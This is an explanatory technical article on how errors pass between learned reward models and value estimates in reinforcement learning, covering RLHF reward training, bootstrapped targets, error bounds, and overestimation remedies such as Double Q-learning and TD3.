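# How errors pass between learned reward models and learned value estimates

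## The two learned models and the paths by which errors travel

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In the textbook setting, a programmer writes the reward as a formula, such as the score in a video game. For many tasks, such as writing a good summary or making a simulated robot do a graceful backflip, nobody can write such a formula, but most people can look at two attempts and pick the better one. Researchers therefore collect these judgements, train a neural network (the reward model) to predict them, and then train the program to score well with that network. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, and it became widely known when OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT.

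Many of these systems contain a second learned network, the value model or critic, which predicts how much reward is still to come from a given point. It learns from the reward model's scores and, very often, from its own earlier predictions. Errors in the reward model can therefore pass into the value model, the value model's own errors can feed back into it, and both can push the program towards the wrong behaviour. If people then judge that behaviour to update the reward model, the errors may return to the reward model. How far an error travels depends on details of the set-up, most of which can be expressed exactly in mathematics.

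### A thermostat's policy, rewards and values

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) introduces the basic terms with the example of a thermostat that keeps a room near 70°F. The state is the current temperature, and the action is to turn the heater on or off. The reward is 1 when the temperature is within 2° of the target and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, possibly with some randomness. In a language model, the policy is the model itself, the state is the text so far, and the action is the next token (a word or part of a word).

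Some invented physics makes the remaining terms concrete. Suppose the room gains 2° per step with the heater on and loses 2° with it off, and the reward depends on the temperature it reaches. The policy turns the heater on below 70° and off otherwise, except at exactly 67°, where it tosses a coin. The return is the sum of all rewards from some moment on, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

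The discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much less later rewards count. Once a room reaches 69°, it swings between 69° and 71° forever, with a reward of 1 at every step, so at γ = 0.9 the return is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

The value V(s) is the expected return from state s when the policy chooses every action. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking a particular action a in state s, with the policy choosing from then on. At 67°, turning the heater on brings the room to 69° at once, for a Q-value of 10. Turning it off leads to two steps without reward and then another coin toss, for a Q-value of about 6.8. The value of 67° is the average of the two, 8.4. The advantage of an action is its Q-value minus the value of the state, here +1.6 for on and −1.6 for off.

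Policy-gradient methods, which most RLHF systems use, make actions with a positive advantage more likely and other actions less likely. The best known of these methods, proximal policy optimization (PPO), normally trains a value model alongside the policy to help estimate the advantage.

### How the reward model learns from comparisons

The usual recipe for a reward model rests on the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the gap between two scores into the probability that a judge prefers the first item:

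P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the network to minimize, over all the recorded comparisons,

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

This loss falls as the network scores the chosen item further above the rejected one. For text, Lambert describes the standard design as a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number at the end of the answer. For simulated robots, *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) applies the same formula to pairs of short clips of behaviour, where a clip's score is the sum of the network's rewards for its individual steps.

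The loss does not fully determine the rewards. It depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score leaves it unchanged, and the zero point of a reward model is arbitrary. For clips, it depends only on the total reward of each clip, so the network can put reward on the wrong step as long as the totals are right. The judgements are also noisy. Cheng and colleagues asked five students with no background in robotics to judge attempts at a backflip, and nearly 40% of the students' choices disagreed with a reward function that experts had written by hand.

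### How the value model learns from returns and from itself

Fitting a value model is a regression problem. For each state that the policy visited, the training code computes a target number and moves the network's prediction towards it. The Monte Carlo return is the most direct target: follow the episode to its end and add up the discounted rewards. It is right on average but noisy, since it depends on every random event along the way. The alternative is to take one real reward and let the value model fill in the rest, which gives the target rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁). This is bootstrapping. It has much less noise, and it is wrong whenever V is wrong about the next state. The gap between the bootstrapped target and the current prediction is the temporal-difference error:

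dₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

If V were exact, dₜ would equal the advantage of the action on average. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, analysed a formula that slides between the one-step estimate and the full return. Generalized advantage estimation adds up temporal-difference errors with shrinking weights:

Âₜ = dₜ + (γλ)dₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²dₜ₊₂ + …

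The setting λ ranges from 0 to 1. At λ = 0, only dₜ remains. At λ = 1, the sum telescopes because the +γV(sₜ₊₁) in dₜ cancels the −γV(sₜ₊₁) in γdₜ₊₁, and later terms cancel in the same way, leaving the Monte Carlo return minus V(sₜ). Adding V(sₜ) back to Âₜ gives a training target for the value model with the same mixture. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), a textbook, computes these targets with frozen parameters so that they stay fixed while the network is trained towards them.

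Schulman and colleagues found that the best λ was between 0.92 and 0.98 for balancing a pole on a cart, and between 0.96 and 0.99 for teaching a simulated two-legged robot to walk. They found pure one-step estimates too biased to work well, and considered bias worse than noise because more data averages out noise but not bias. They tried both Monte Carlo returns and the λ mixture as targets for the value model, and noticed no difference in performance.

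The value model and the policy can be trained with different values of λ. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes a setup for language models in which the value model learns from Monte Carlo returns (λ = 1) while the policy's advantages use a smaller λ. The policy then still learns from the value model's predictions, but the value model itself never does.

### Four paths, and the loops they can form

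| Path | What carries the error | Does it close a loop? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model to value model | Scores inside the value model's targets | Not alone |
| Value model to itself | Predictions inside bootstrapped targets | Yes, whenever those targets bootstrap |
| Both models to the policy | Advantages that set the direction of each policy update | Not alone |
| Policy to reward model | Policy outputs that people compare | Yes, if someone retrains the reward model on them |

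The value model's errors feed back fastest through its own targets, because this happens at every update. With an unchanging policy and a separate table entry for every state, each full pass multiplies an old error by at most γ, so errors shrink toward zero. Problems can arise when correcting the estimate for one state also changes the estimates for others, as in a neural network. They can also arise when the targets use the action with the highest estimate, because the highest of several noisy estimates is usually too high.

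A wider feedback loop passes through the policy, even if the reward model never changes. Errors in the value model alter the policy, which then produces the states and rewards the value model learns from next. With Monte Carlo targets, this loop mostly helps, because fresh returns contain no value estimates and can correct the old ones. The returns can't correct errors in the reward model, because they are made up of its scores.

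In ordinary RLHF, developers fit the reward model to comparisons, freeze it, and then optimize the policy against it. Optimization can push the policy toward answers that the reward model mistakenly scores too high, but the policy can't change the reward model's mistakes. Lambert notes that by 2026 leading language models went through many rounds of training. If a round includes training a reward model on new comparisons of the latest policy's answers, the policy can influence the errors of the next reward model.

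Work on simulated robots often closes the loop within a single run. In the algorithm of Cheng and colleagues, the reward model scores the policy's behaviour, a Q-network (a value model for state–action pairs) learns from those scores, and the policy learns from the Q-network. At regular intervals the algorithm draws clips from the stored behaviour, asks for new judgements, retrains the reward model and recomputes every stored reward, so all four paths are active. At the other extreme, in Kong and Yang's *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning* (2023), the program explores without any reward, then asks a human about a small set of the situations it met, and finally plans a policy from the stored data with no further interaction, so that policy's behaviour never reaches the reward model.

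Noisy comparisons can greatly reduce a policy's performance. Cheng and colleagues tested PEBBLE, an earlier algorithm of the same closed-loop kind, on a simulated walking task. It scored about 877 with error-free comparisons and about 431 when 30% of the comparisons were flipped. They attributed part of the drop to the Q-network, which became biased by learning from a biased reward model and then undid skills the policy had learned in pre-training. That seems plausible, although the two scores cannot separate the Q-network's share of the drop from the reward model's.

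### How large a value error a reward error can cause

The first path in the table has a known upper limit. Write e(s, a) for the learned reward minus the true one, and keep the policy unchanged. Under either reward, the exact Q-value satisfies the same recursion:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[Q(s′, a′)]

where s′ and a′ are the next state and action. Subtract the true version from the learned one and call the difference ΔQ:

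ΔQ(s, a) = e(s, a) + γ · E[ΔQ(s′, a′)]

Now take absolute values and average over the situations that the policy meets. Let δ be the average size of the reward error and D the average size of ΔQ. Then D ≤ δ + γD, which rearranges to

D ≤ δ/(1 − γ)

Cheng and colleagues prove this in *RIME* by unrolling the recursion into δ + γδ + γ²δ + …, the same sum. Replacing the average at the next moment with D assumes that the mix of situations stays the same from one moment to the next, which holds for a process that has settled down but not for every task. In a worst-case version that doesn't need this assumption, if no single reward is off by more than ε, no value is off by more than ε/(1 − γ). *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) states this bound as part of the simulation lemma, a standard result on how errors in a model of a task affect values.

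With δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 0.1/0.01 = 10. At γ = 0.9 it is 1, and at γ = 0.999 it is 100.

The bound of ε/(1 − γ) on the value error can't be lowered without further assumptions. When γ = 0.99, a reward model that overestimates every reward by exactly 0.1 produces a value error of exactly 10, which equals the bound. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) derives the tightest possible bound when both the rewards and the transitions between states are wrong, and with correct transitions it reduces to the same ε/(1 − γ). *On Training in Imagination* (2026), which covers policies trained inside a learned simulator, derives the same reward term plus a separate one for errors in the simulated dynamics.

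However, 10 is the maximum, reached only if all the errors have the same sign. If each step's error is instead +0.1 or −0.1 with equal chance and independent of the others, the discounted sum of errors along one path has a standard deviation of 0.1/√(1 − γ²), about 0.7. Systematic errors are therefore the main concern, and one would expect them from a network that has incorrectly learned some feature of good behaviour.

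The bound applies to exact values under the learned reward, so it doesn't include any error the value model makes in estimating them. It also holds for one policy at a time, with δ measured on that policy's own behaviour. Training changes the policy and tends to move it towards whatever the reward model overrates, so δ measured at the start of training may be a poor guide to δ at the end.

### Shifts that cancel and errors that do not

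A value error of 10 may ruin the policy or leave it unchanged, depending on whether it shifts every action's Q-value equally. In the thermostat example, with γ = 0.99 and a policy that always heats below 70°, the Q-values at 67° are 100 for on and about 98 for off. An error of 10 in just one of them could reverse their order, because it is five times the gap between them. But if the reward model overrates every temperature by 0.1, both Q-values rise by 10 and the gap stays the same, so the policy doesn't change.

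That holds for any continuing task (one that never ends). Adding a constant c to the reward adds c/(1 − γ) to every value and does not change the ranking of actions. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the size of this offset with three states visited in a circle, where moving from A to B earns 3 and the other moves earn nothing. At γ = 0.8 the values of A and B are 6.15 and 3.93. At γ = 0.99 they are 101.01 and 98.99. The gap barely changes (2.22 against 2.02), but at γ = 0.99 the network has to represent it on top of an offset of 100.

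A constant shift in the rewards is harmless in principle, but in practice a small proportional error in learning the resulting offset can hide the differences that matter. Naik and colleagues found that standard methods performed much worse after such a shift, while methods that first subtract the average reward were unaffected. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) reports that the same correction works for a large common offset across a range of deep learning algorithms. This is particularly relevant to reward models because comparisons between clips of equal length don't determine the constant.

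In tasks that can end, adding a constant to the reward at every step can change which policy is best. Schulman and colleagues used this effect deliberately when they gave their walking robot an extra 0.2 at every step. Episodes ended when the robot fell, so the constant rewarded staying upright. If an arbitrary zero point added the same 0.2 by accident, it would favour long episodes in a task where the goal is to finish quickly.

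Uneven errors are worse, and how much worse depends on where the actions lead. Suppose the reward model overrates only the temperatures inside the thermostat's target band, by 0.1. Turning the heater on reaches the band two steps sooner than turning it off, but both actions end up there, so their Q-values rise by 10 and 9.8, and the gap between them changes by only 0.2. If two actions instead lead permanently to different places, and the model overrates only the first action's destination by 0.1, the gap changes by nearly 10. A true difference of 2 in favour of the second action then becomes an apparent difference of about 8 in favour of the first.

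### One reward at the end of an answer

In language-model training, unlike with a thermostat, the reward model usually gives one score to the complete answer. Lambert explains that implementations set γ = 1 because the answer counts as a single action. The formula δ/(1 − γ), which would divide by zero at γ = 1, does not apply here because it adds up an error at every step forever, and there is only one reward that can be wrong.

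For a prompt x and the part of the answer written so far, the value is the expected final score:

V(x, y so far) = E[r(x, full answer) | x, y so far]

An error in the reward model therefore enters the value as an average over the possible completions. If the reward model overrates every answer by 0.1, the value at every token is too high by 0.1, regardless of the answer's length. If it overrates only answers with a confident tone, the value at each token is too high by 0.1 times the probability that the answer will turn out confident. In both cases, the error spreads to earlier tokens but does not accumulate. Many systems also subtract a small penalty at each token for drifting away from the original model. The code computes this penalty directly from the two models' probabilities, so it adds no reward-model error. Errors can accumulate when the reward model scores several steps of an answer.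 With K scores and γ = 1, the error in the value can reach K times the error in a single score.

A constant shift in the reward is also harmless in this setting, whatever the answer's length, because each answer receives exactly one score. The reward model is normally trained on comparisons between answers to the same prompt, so its zero point can differ from prompt to prompt without affecting its loss. The value model then has to learn a separate offset for each prompt.

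The same pattern occurs in systems that generate images in a series of steps. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) uses a reward only at the end and sets both γ and λ to 1, which leaves a plain Monte Carlo estimate with no bootstrapping.

### Errors in the baseline and errors in the next state

Whether a value error reaches the policy depends on where it sits in the formula. Policy-gradient methods move the policy's parameters along the average of Â · ∇log π(a|s), where π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s and the gradient is the direction that makes the action more likely. In the one-step estimate, V(sₜ) is a baseline, subtracted whatever the action was, and V(sₜ₊₁) stands in for the future that the action led to. Let e(s) be the value model's error in state s. The two contributions to the average update, leaving out the minus sign of the first, are:

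Baseline: E[e(s) ∇log π(a|s)] = e(s) Σₐ ∇π(a|s) = e(s) ∇1 = 0

Next state: E[γe(s′) ∇log π(a|s)] = γ Σₐ ∇π(a|s) E[e(s′) | s, a], which is generally not 0

The first line holds because the probabilities of all the actions add up to 1, and the gradient of a constant is zero. In the second line, the error depends on the action through the state it leads to, so it cannot be factored out of the sum. That sum is zero only if the expected error is the same after every action.

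In the example of the coin-tossing thermostat with γ = 0.9, an error in V(67°) shifts the estimated advantages of on and off by the same amount, so it does not change which action looks better. But overestimating V(65°) by 4 raises the bootstrapped estimate for turning the heater off from 6.8 to 10.4, above the 10 for turning it on, and the policy learns to let the room get cold. Even an equal error in every state can mislead the policy if episodes end. A finished answer has no next-state value, so a critic that is uniformly too low before the end makes stopping look better than continuing.

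For general λ, the value model's errors enter the advantage estimate as

−e(sₜ) + γ(1 − λ)[e(sₜ₊₁) + γλe(sₜ₊₂) + (γλ)²e(sₜ₊₃) + …]

At λ = 1 everything after the first term disappears, and the first term cancels on average. This is why, as Schulman and colleagues showed, λ = 1 introduces no bias however inaccurate the value model is. Values of λ just below 1 give less protection than they seem to. At γ = 1, moving λ closer to 1 mostly spreads the weight over more future states. Wei and colleagues point out that, with λ fixed, the Monte Carlo return gets less weight at the early steps as episodes get longer. For the first token of a 100-token answer at λ = 0.95, the Monte Carlo return gets 0.95⁹⁹ of the weight, about 0.6%, and estimates that bootstrap from the value model get the rest.

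The cancellation holds only on average. In any one batch, a poor baseline adds noise, and a larger batch reduces that noise but not the bias from next-state errors. The cancellation also requires that the baseline not depend on the action the policy took. For this reason, Schulman and colleagues update the policy before the value model. If the value model were updated first, it could overfit the latest batch and drive every temporal-difference error to zero, and the policy would learn nothing from that batch.

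No setting of λ protects the policy from errors in the reward model. The Monte Carlo return is a sum of the reward model's scores, so at λ = 1 training optimizes the policy for those scores without bias, including the wrong ones.

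## Overestimation in value estimates trained on their own predictions

A value model can make large errors even when every reward is correct. Bootstrapping uses the model's own predictions to compute its training targets, and some algorithms tend to select predictions that are too high. Most research on this problem used video games and simulated robots whose rewards came from a formula rather than a reward model. This makes the errors easier to trace, because when the rewards are exact, any error in the values must come from the value learning.

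### The maximum of several noisy estimates

Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, is the simplest algorithm with this flaw. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for every action in every state. After each step it moves the estimate for the action it took towards

r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

which is the reward plus the discounted value of whichever action looks best in the next state. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, showed that this maximum can be too high on average even if every estimate in it is unbiased. Some estimates are too high by chance and others too low, and the maximum usually falls on one that is too high.

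Take a state with four actions, each with a true value of 0, and let each estimate have an independent error anywhere between −1 and 1 with equal probability. The chance that one error is below x is (1 + x)/2, so the chance that all four are below x is ((1 + x)/2)⁴. The average of the largest error under that distribution is

(4 − 1)/(4 + 1) = 0.6

If four actions each have a true value of 0, and their estimates have independent errors distributed uniformly between −1 and 1, the maximum of the estimates is too high by 0.6 on average. If the target used the average of the four estimates instead, the errors would tend to cancel. For n such actions and errors between −ε and ε, the average excess in the maximum is ε(n − 1)/(n + 1), which approaches ε as n grows.

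Bootstrapping then passes this excess back to earlier states. At γ = 0.99, the first target is too high by 0.99 × 0.6 = 0.594. Once the estimates in the next state have an average bias of B, the target is too high by 0.99 × (B + 0.6). The bias stops growing when this error equals B, at B = 59.4, even though every true value is 0.

That figure is close to a worst case. It assumes that the errors are independent and uniform, that all four actions are equally good in every state, and that new errors of the same size occur at every step and never average out. If one action were better than the rest by more than 2, the error ranges could not overlap and the bias would vanish. Thrun and Schwartz expected large biases in fine-grained navigation, where many moves are about equally good, and small ones in board games, where few moves are good. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van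 Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2016) proves a lower bound on the bias that does not require independent errors. For m equally good actions whose errors sum to zero and have a mean square of C, the maximum is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)). With four actions and C = 1/3, the mean square of the uniform errors above, the bound is 0.33.

An excess of 59.4 in every state would be harmless in a continuing task, because equal shifts cancel. Thrun and Schwartz explained how the excess can still do damage when the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal. Discounting makes the correct values fall with distance from the goal, so the policy reaches it by moving towards higher values. If the maximum adds more at each step than discounting takes away, states far from the goal look as good as near ones, and the policy can no longer use the values to find the goal. With five actions and errors of up to 0.1,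 they expected Q-learning to fail at any γ above about 0.94 if the full excess recurred along the path. They also calculated that, even with correct values for all the later steps, no discount factor would work for a 60-step path unless the errors stayed below 0.0094, less than 1% of the reward.

Their experiments fitted this account. A simulated robot had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle, and their best learning method failed completely at γ = 0.98 and above. With one kind of neural network, the estimates were often too high by 10 or more, although no value in the task could exceed 1.

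### Choosing with one estimate and scoring with another

The bias arises because Q-learning uses the same number to choose an action and to say how good that action is. Van Hasselt (2010), in *Double Q-learning*, separated the two jobs by keeping two tables of estimates, A and B, and updating them as follows:

1. Choose an action using both tables, for instance their average, and observe the reward r and the next state s′.
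2. Pick one of the tables at random to update.
3. If it is A, find the action a* with the highest estimate in A for the state s′.
4. Move A's estimate for the original state and action towards r + γQ_B(s′, a*), which uses B's estimate of a*.

If step 2 picks B, the tables swap roles. Because B learned from different experiences, its error on a* is unrelated to the luck that made a* look best in A. In the example with four equal actions, the expected score is 0 instead of 0.6.

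Van Hasselt compared Q-learning and Double Q-learning on roulette, with 170 possible $1 bets and the option of walking away. Nearly every bet loses 5.3 cents on average. After 100,000 rounds of updates at γ = 0.95, Q-learning valued every bet at between $22.63 and $22.67. A better step-size schedule lowered the estimates to about $9.60, which is still far too high. Double Q-learning converged much faster. The experiment used no neural network, so all the noise came from the wheel. Q-learning overestimated all the bets by almost the same amount, which barely affected their ranking. The overestimation was harmful because walking away ends the game and so has a fixed value of $0, which made betting look better than leaving.

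In a small grid world with very noisy rewards, Double Q-learning found much better policies than Q-learning, although its value estimate for the starting state was hardly more accurate. The size of a value error can therefore be a poor measure of how much it harms the policy.

Van Hasselt and two colleagues at DeepMind later carried the idea over to deep Q-networks (DQN), the method with which DeepMind had trained programs to play Atari games from the screen image. DQN already contains two networks. One is in training (the online network), and the other is a frozen copy (the target network), which the code refreshes every 10,000 steps so that the targets don't shift with each update. Plain DQN takes the maximum over the target network's estimates. Double DQN changes only the target:

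r + γ Q_target(s′, a*), where a* is the action with the highest Q_online(s′, a)

The separation is incomplete. Right after each refresh the two networks are identical, and for a moment the method is ordinary Q-learning again.

DQN overestimated its values in all 49 games that van Hasselt and colleagues tested, by amounts that varied widely. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, scores fell as the estimates rose sharply. In Pong, DQN played optimally even though its values were slightly too high. Double DQN raised the median score from 93.5% to 114.7% of a human tester's. Only the target differed between the two programs, so the comparison still counts as evidence even though later methods have passed those scores.

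### Overestimation without a maximum

A robot's actions are usually continuous, such as the torque at each joint, so an algorithm cannot compare the estimated value of every one. Actor–critic methods instead train a policy (the actor) to choose actions that a learned value estimate (the critic) rates highly. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, proved that these methods also overestimate values.

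Their argument compares two small updates to the same policy. One follows the critic and produces the policy π_c. The other is hypothetical: it follows the true values, which nobody knows during training, and produces π_t. Write Q̂ for the critic's average estimate of a policy's actions and Q for their true average value. Then

Q̂(π_c) ≥ Q̂(π_t) ≥ Q(π_t) ≥ Q(π_c)

The left-hand inequality holds because π_c came from the step that raises the critic's estimate fastest. The right-hand one holds because π_t came from the step that raises the true value fastest. The middle one assumes that the critic does not underestimate the value of π_t on average. Under that assumption, the critic overestimates the value of π_c, the policy that training actually produces. Following the critic's gradient is in effect a slow way of taking a maximum, and it also favours overestimates.

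The overestimate in one update may be tiny, but it can compound over later updates. If the critic overestimates the value of a poor action, the policy moves towards that action, and the critic's next targets then include the overestimate.

Fujimoto and colleagues measured overestimation in DDPG, a standard actor–critic method of the time, on two simulated walking tasks. On both tasks, the critic's average estimate over 10,000 states was clearly above the average discounted return of 1,000 episodes under the current policy. Double DQN's remedy hardly helped, because the policy changed so slowly that the current and target networks were nearly the same. Using two separate actor–critic pairs, in the style of Double Q-learning, reduced the overestimation but did not eliminate it, because the pairs shared their data and learned from each other's estimates.

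Their own algorithm, TD3, trains two critics and uses the smaller of their estimates in the target for both:

y = r + γ min(Q₁′(s′, ã), Q₂′(s′, ã)), where ã = π′(s′) + noise

The primes mark slowly updated copies of the networks. Taking the minimum makes the value estimate more likely to be too low than too high. Fujimoto and colleagues considered underestimation less harmful, because training moves the policy toward actions whose values are overestimated and away from those whose values are underestimated.

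The noise in ã, called target smoothing, is a small random change to the action, with a standard deviation of 0.2 and a limit of 0.5 in either direction. It makes the critic learn similar values for similar actions, so a narrow, mistaken peak in the value estimates has less effect on the target. TD3 also updates the policy only once for every two updates of the critics, so the critics' errors can shrink before each policy update.

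An experiment on the one-legged Hopper robot supports the delay. With a fixed policy, the value estimates converged whether the target network changed slowly or copied the critic at every step. When the policy was also learning from the critic, fast-changing targets made the estimates diverge sharply. Feedback between the policy and the critic therefore seems to have caused much of the divergence in this experiment.

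Fujimoto and colleagues also removed each component in turn. The numbers are average returns in the 2018 experiments, and higher is better:

| Version | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full TD3 | 9,533 | 3,305 | 4,565 | 4,185 |
| One critic's estimate, no minimum | 9,793 | 1,837 | 2,579 | 850 |
| No delay in policy updates | 9,590 | 2,407 | 4,695 | 3,754 |
| No target smoothing | 8,988 | 2,393 | 4,034 | 4,155 |

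Without the minimum, the return fell by about 80% on Ant but rose slightly on HalfCheetah, so how much overestimation matters depends on the task.

### Estimates that are too low

Both remedies can overshoot and produce underestimates. Double Q-learning does this when the actions differ in value, because it sometimes chooses a worse action and then scores it correctly. Suppose two actions have true values of 0 and −1, with the same uniform errors as before. The worse action looks better one time in eight, so the double estimate of the maximum averages −0.125. The plain maximum averages +0.042, an error a third as large. With four equal actions, the double estimate has no bias and the plain maximum is 0.6 too high. Which method is more accurate therefore depends on how close together the true values are.

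TD3's minimum has a downward bias of its own. The smaller of two independent errors between −1 and 1 averages −1/3, which could accumulate to −33 at γ = 0.99. In practice the policy's preference for overrated actions pushes the other way. Saglam, Duran and colleagues (2021), in *Estimation Error Correction in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic Actor-Critic Methods*, worked out which effect wins when the two critics' errors follow bell curves. If both errors have mean μ, standard deviation σ and correlation ρ, the expected error of the minimum is

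μ − σ√((1 − ρ)/π), with π ≈ 3.14

For uncorrelated critics, this is negative once σ exceeds about 1.8μ. At a correlation of 0.9, σ must exceed 5.6μ, because two critics that make nearly the same mistakes do little to prevent either kind of bias. When Saglam and colleagues compared TD3's estimates with actual returns, the estimates started too high and later fell below the true values. On some tasks, including Ant, the underestimation kept growing.

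Whether underestimation is less harmful than overestimation depends partly on the data. A policy that can still gather experience will try an action whose value is overestimated, and the lower-than-expected rewards will tend to correct the estimate. It may never try an action whose value is underestimated, so that error can persist. With a fixed dataset, overestimates also go uncorrected for actions that are absent from the data.

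Saglam and colleagues proposed adding a third critic and using the target min(max(Q₁, Q₂), Q₃). If the three critics' errors are independent and uniform, the target's error averages −1/6, half the bias of the plain minimum. The method adds no setting to tune, and it improved on TD3's results across their 12 simulated control tasks.

*Ensemble Bootstrapping for Q-Learning* (Peer, Tessler and colleagues, 2021) extended Double Q-learning to a larger group of estimates, in which one member chooses the action and the average of all the others scores it. Peer and colleagues illustrated the problem with a very short game. One opening move ends the game with a reward of 0, and the other leads to a choice among several actions whose payoffs are drawn from the same distribution. When those payoffs averaged −0.2, Q-learning overestimated them and tended to continue when it should have stopped. When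 they averaged +0.2, Double Q-learning did worse, which Peer and colleagues attribute to its tendency to underestimate. Their method did best on a mixture of such games. Its estimates were still too low, but the error shrank as the group grew. With five members, it also matched or beat DQN and Double DQN on all 11 Atari games they tried.

All these methods fix the strength of the correction in advance. Dorka, Welschehold and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptively Calibrated Critic Estimates for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, adjust it during training by comparing the critic's estimates with the returns that the policy has recently earned. In their version of TD3, each critic's target uses

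βQₖ + (1 − β) min(Q₁, Q₂)

where Qₖ is that critic's own estimate. Every so often the algorithm adds up the gaps between recent returns and estimates and moves β in the direction of the total. If the estimates were too high, β falls and the target leans towards the minimum. If they were too low, β rises. The noisy returns never enter the targets directly, so the targets stay stable.

Dorka and colleagues applied the same idea to a method that controls overestimation by discarding the highest predictions of several critics. The best number to discard differed greatly between tasks and changed during training, suggesting that no fixed correction works everywhere. Calibration also brought the estimates closer to the actual returns. But β is a single number for all states and actions, so it can remove the average bias while leaving some actions overrated relative to others. If the reward is learned,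 the critic could also be perfectly calibrated to incorrect scores.

### How bootstrapped estimates can diverge

The biases described so far have limits, such as the 59.4 in the first example. Under some conditions, value estimates grow without limit, even when the update takes no maximum and there is no noise.

In a standard two-state example, the value model has one parameter, w, and predicts w for state 1 and 2w for state 2. State 1 always leads to state 2, the episode then ends, and there are no rewards, so the correct w is 0. Suppose the model is trained only on the step from state 1 to state 2, with γ = 0.99 and w starting slightly above 0. The target for state 1 is 0.99 × 2w, or 1.98w. This is nearly twice the prediction, so each update raises w, which also raises the target. With a step size of 0.1, w grows by 9.8% at each update and by a factor of more than 11,000 in 100 updates.

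The growth depends on three features of the set-up, and removing any one of them stops it:

- **Bootstrapping.** The Monte Carlo return from state 1 is 0, so training on it would shrink w.
- **Function approximation.** With a separate table entry for each state, raising the value of state 1 would leave the value of state 2 where it was, and the target would stay put.
- **Off-policy data**, meaning data whose mix of situations differs from what the current policy would meet. A policy that reaches state 2 also takes the final step from there. Training on that step would pull w down about four times as hard as the other step pushes it up.

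This combination is commonly called the deadly triad, a name that *Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (Abraham, Shi and Finn, 2026) also uses. A target network does not remove the danger. In the example, w would settle at 1.98 times its old value between refreshes of the target network, so it would nearly double with each refresh.

DQN, Double DQN and TD3 have all three features, because they bootstrap with neural networks and replay old experience. Yet they often train without diverging. Van Hasselt and colleagues considered the triad as an explanation for DQN's unstable runs but judged overestimation the more likely cause, because Double DQN has the same three features and was far more stable. The Hopper experiment also supports this explanation, because its estimates diverged only when the policy was learning from them. Value models for language models usually learn from the policy's own recent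 answers, so their training is less off-policy.

### A single reward that inflates its own value

*Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes another form of overestimation, found in research on Atari games. It begins with a real reward and involves more than taking the maximum of noisy estimates.

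A typical Q-network processes the screen image in layers that all actions share, then has a separate output for each action. Successive screens look much alike, so the network gives the same action similar values on both. Suppose the program took action a in state s, earned a positive reward, and now replays that step in training. The update raises Q(s, a) and also Q(s′, a), the value of the same action in the next state. Action a is then more likely to have the highest value in s′. If it does, the target is r + γQ(s′, a), which the update has just raised, so the next replay raises Q(s, a) again.

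If training replays a single step repeatedly and the same action always has the highest estimated value, the estimate approaches r/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that the agent receives only once would then count as 100, as if the agent received it at every step forever.

As evidence, Chen and colleagues trained a program on the game Alien, which has 18 actions. In batches of 32 replayed steps, they counted how often the action with the highest value in the next state was the one the program had just taken. The counts were consistently higher than the 1.8 or so per batch expected by chance. This fits their account but doesn't prove it, because in many games an action that is right in one frame is also right in the next.

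They did not study learned rewards, where the same mechanism would matter. With exact values, a reward model that overrates one step by 0.1 adds at most 0.1 to that step's value, provided the step does not recur. In the idealized loop, the same error could grow to 10 at γ = 0.99, which is the most that an error of 0.1 at every step can cause.

### Bias that grows with the horizon

The bias also tends to grow with the number of steps between an action and its consequences. Fujimoto and colleagues give an identity that makes the reason plain. Suppose that after training each prediction still misses its target by some amount, and let δₖ be the target minus the prediction at step k. Substituting each prediction into the one before it gives

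Q̂(s₀, a₀) = E[(r₀ − δ₀) + γ(r₁ − δ₁) + γ²(r₂ − δ₂) + …]

A leftover error in the value model thus accumulates just as a reward error does, and the two add up. At γ = 0.99, if the reward model overestimates the reward by 0.1 at every step and the value model settles 0.1 above its targets, the value is 20 too high. The identity also means that a small temporal-difference error is weak evidence of accurate values when the horizon is long.

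Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested whether more data would solve the problem in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*. They recorded up to a billion steps for each of several simulated robot tasks, such as moving eight cubes or steering a humanoid through a giant maze. None of the four standard methods they tried solved all the tasks, and success rates often levelled off far below 100%. Making the networks up to 35 times larger improved results on some tasks, but not enough to master them.

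One experiment isolated the effect of the horizon with a task like a combination lock. The task has H states in a row, each with two actions. The correct action moves the program one state forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. Every step gives a reward of −1 until the program reaches the end. The experiment compared ordinary DQN, which bootstraps after every step, with a version that adds up 64 real rewards before it bootstraps. Both had data that covered the task fully and the same correct values to learn. As H rose from 256 to 4,096, the one-step version's performance fell faster, and its Q-values had larger errors.

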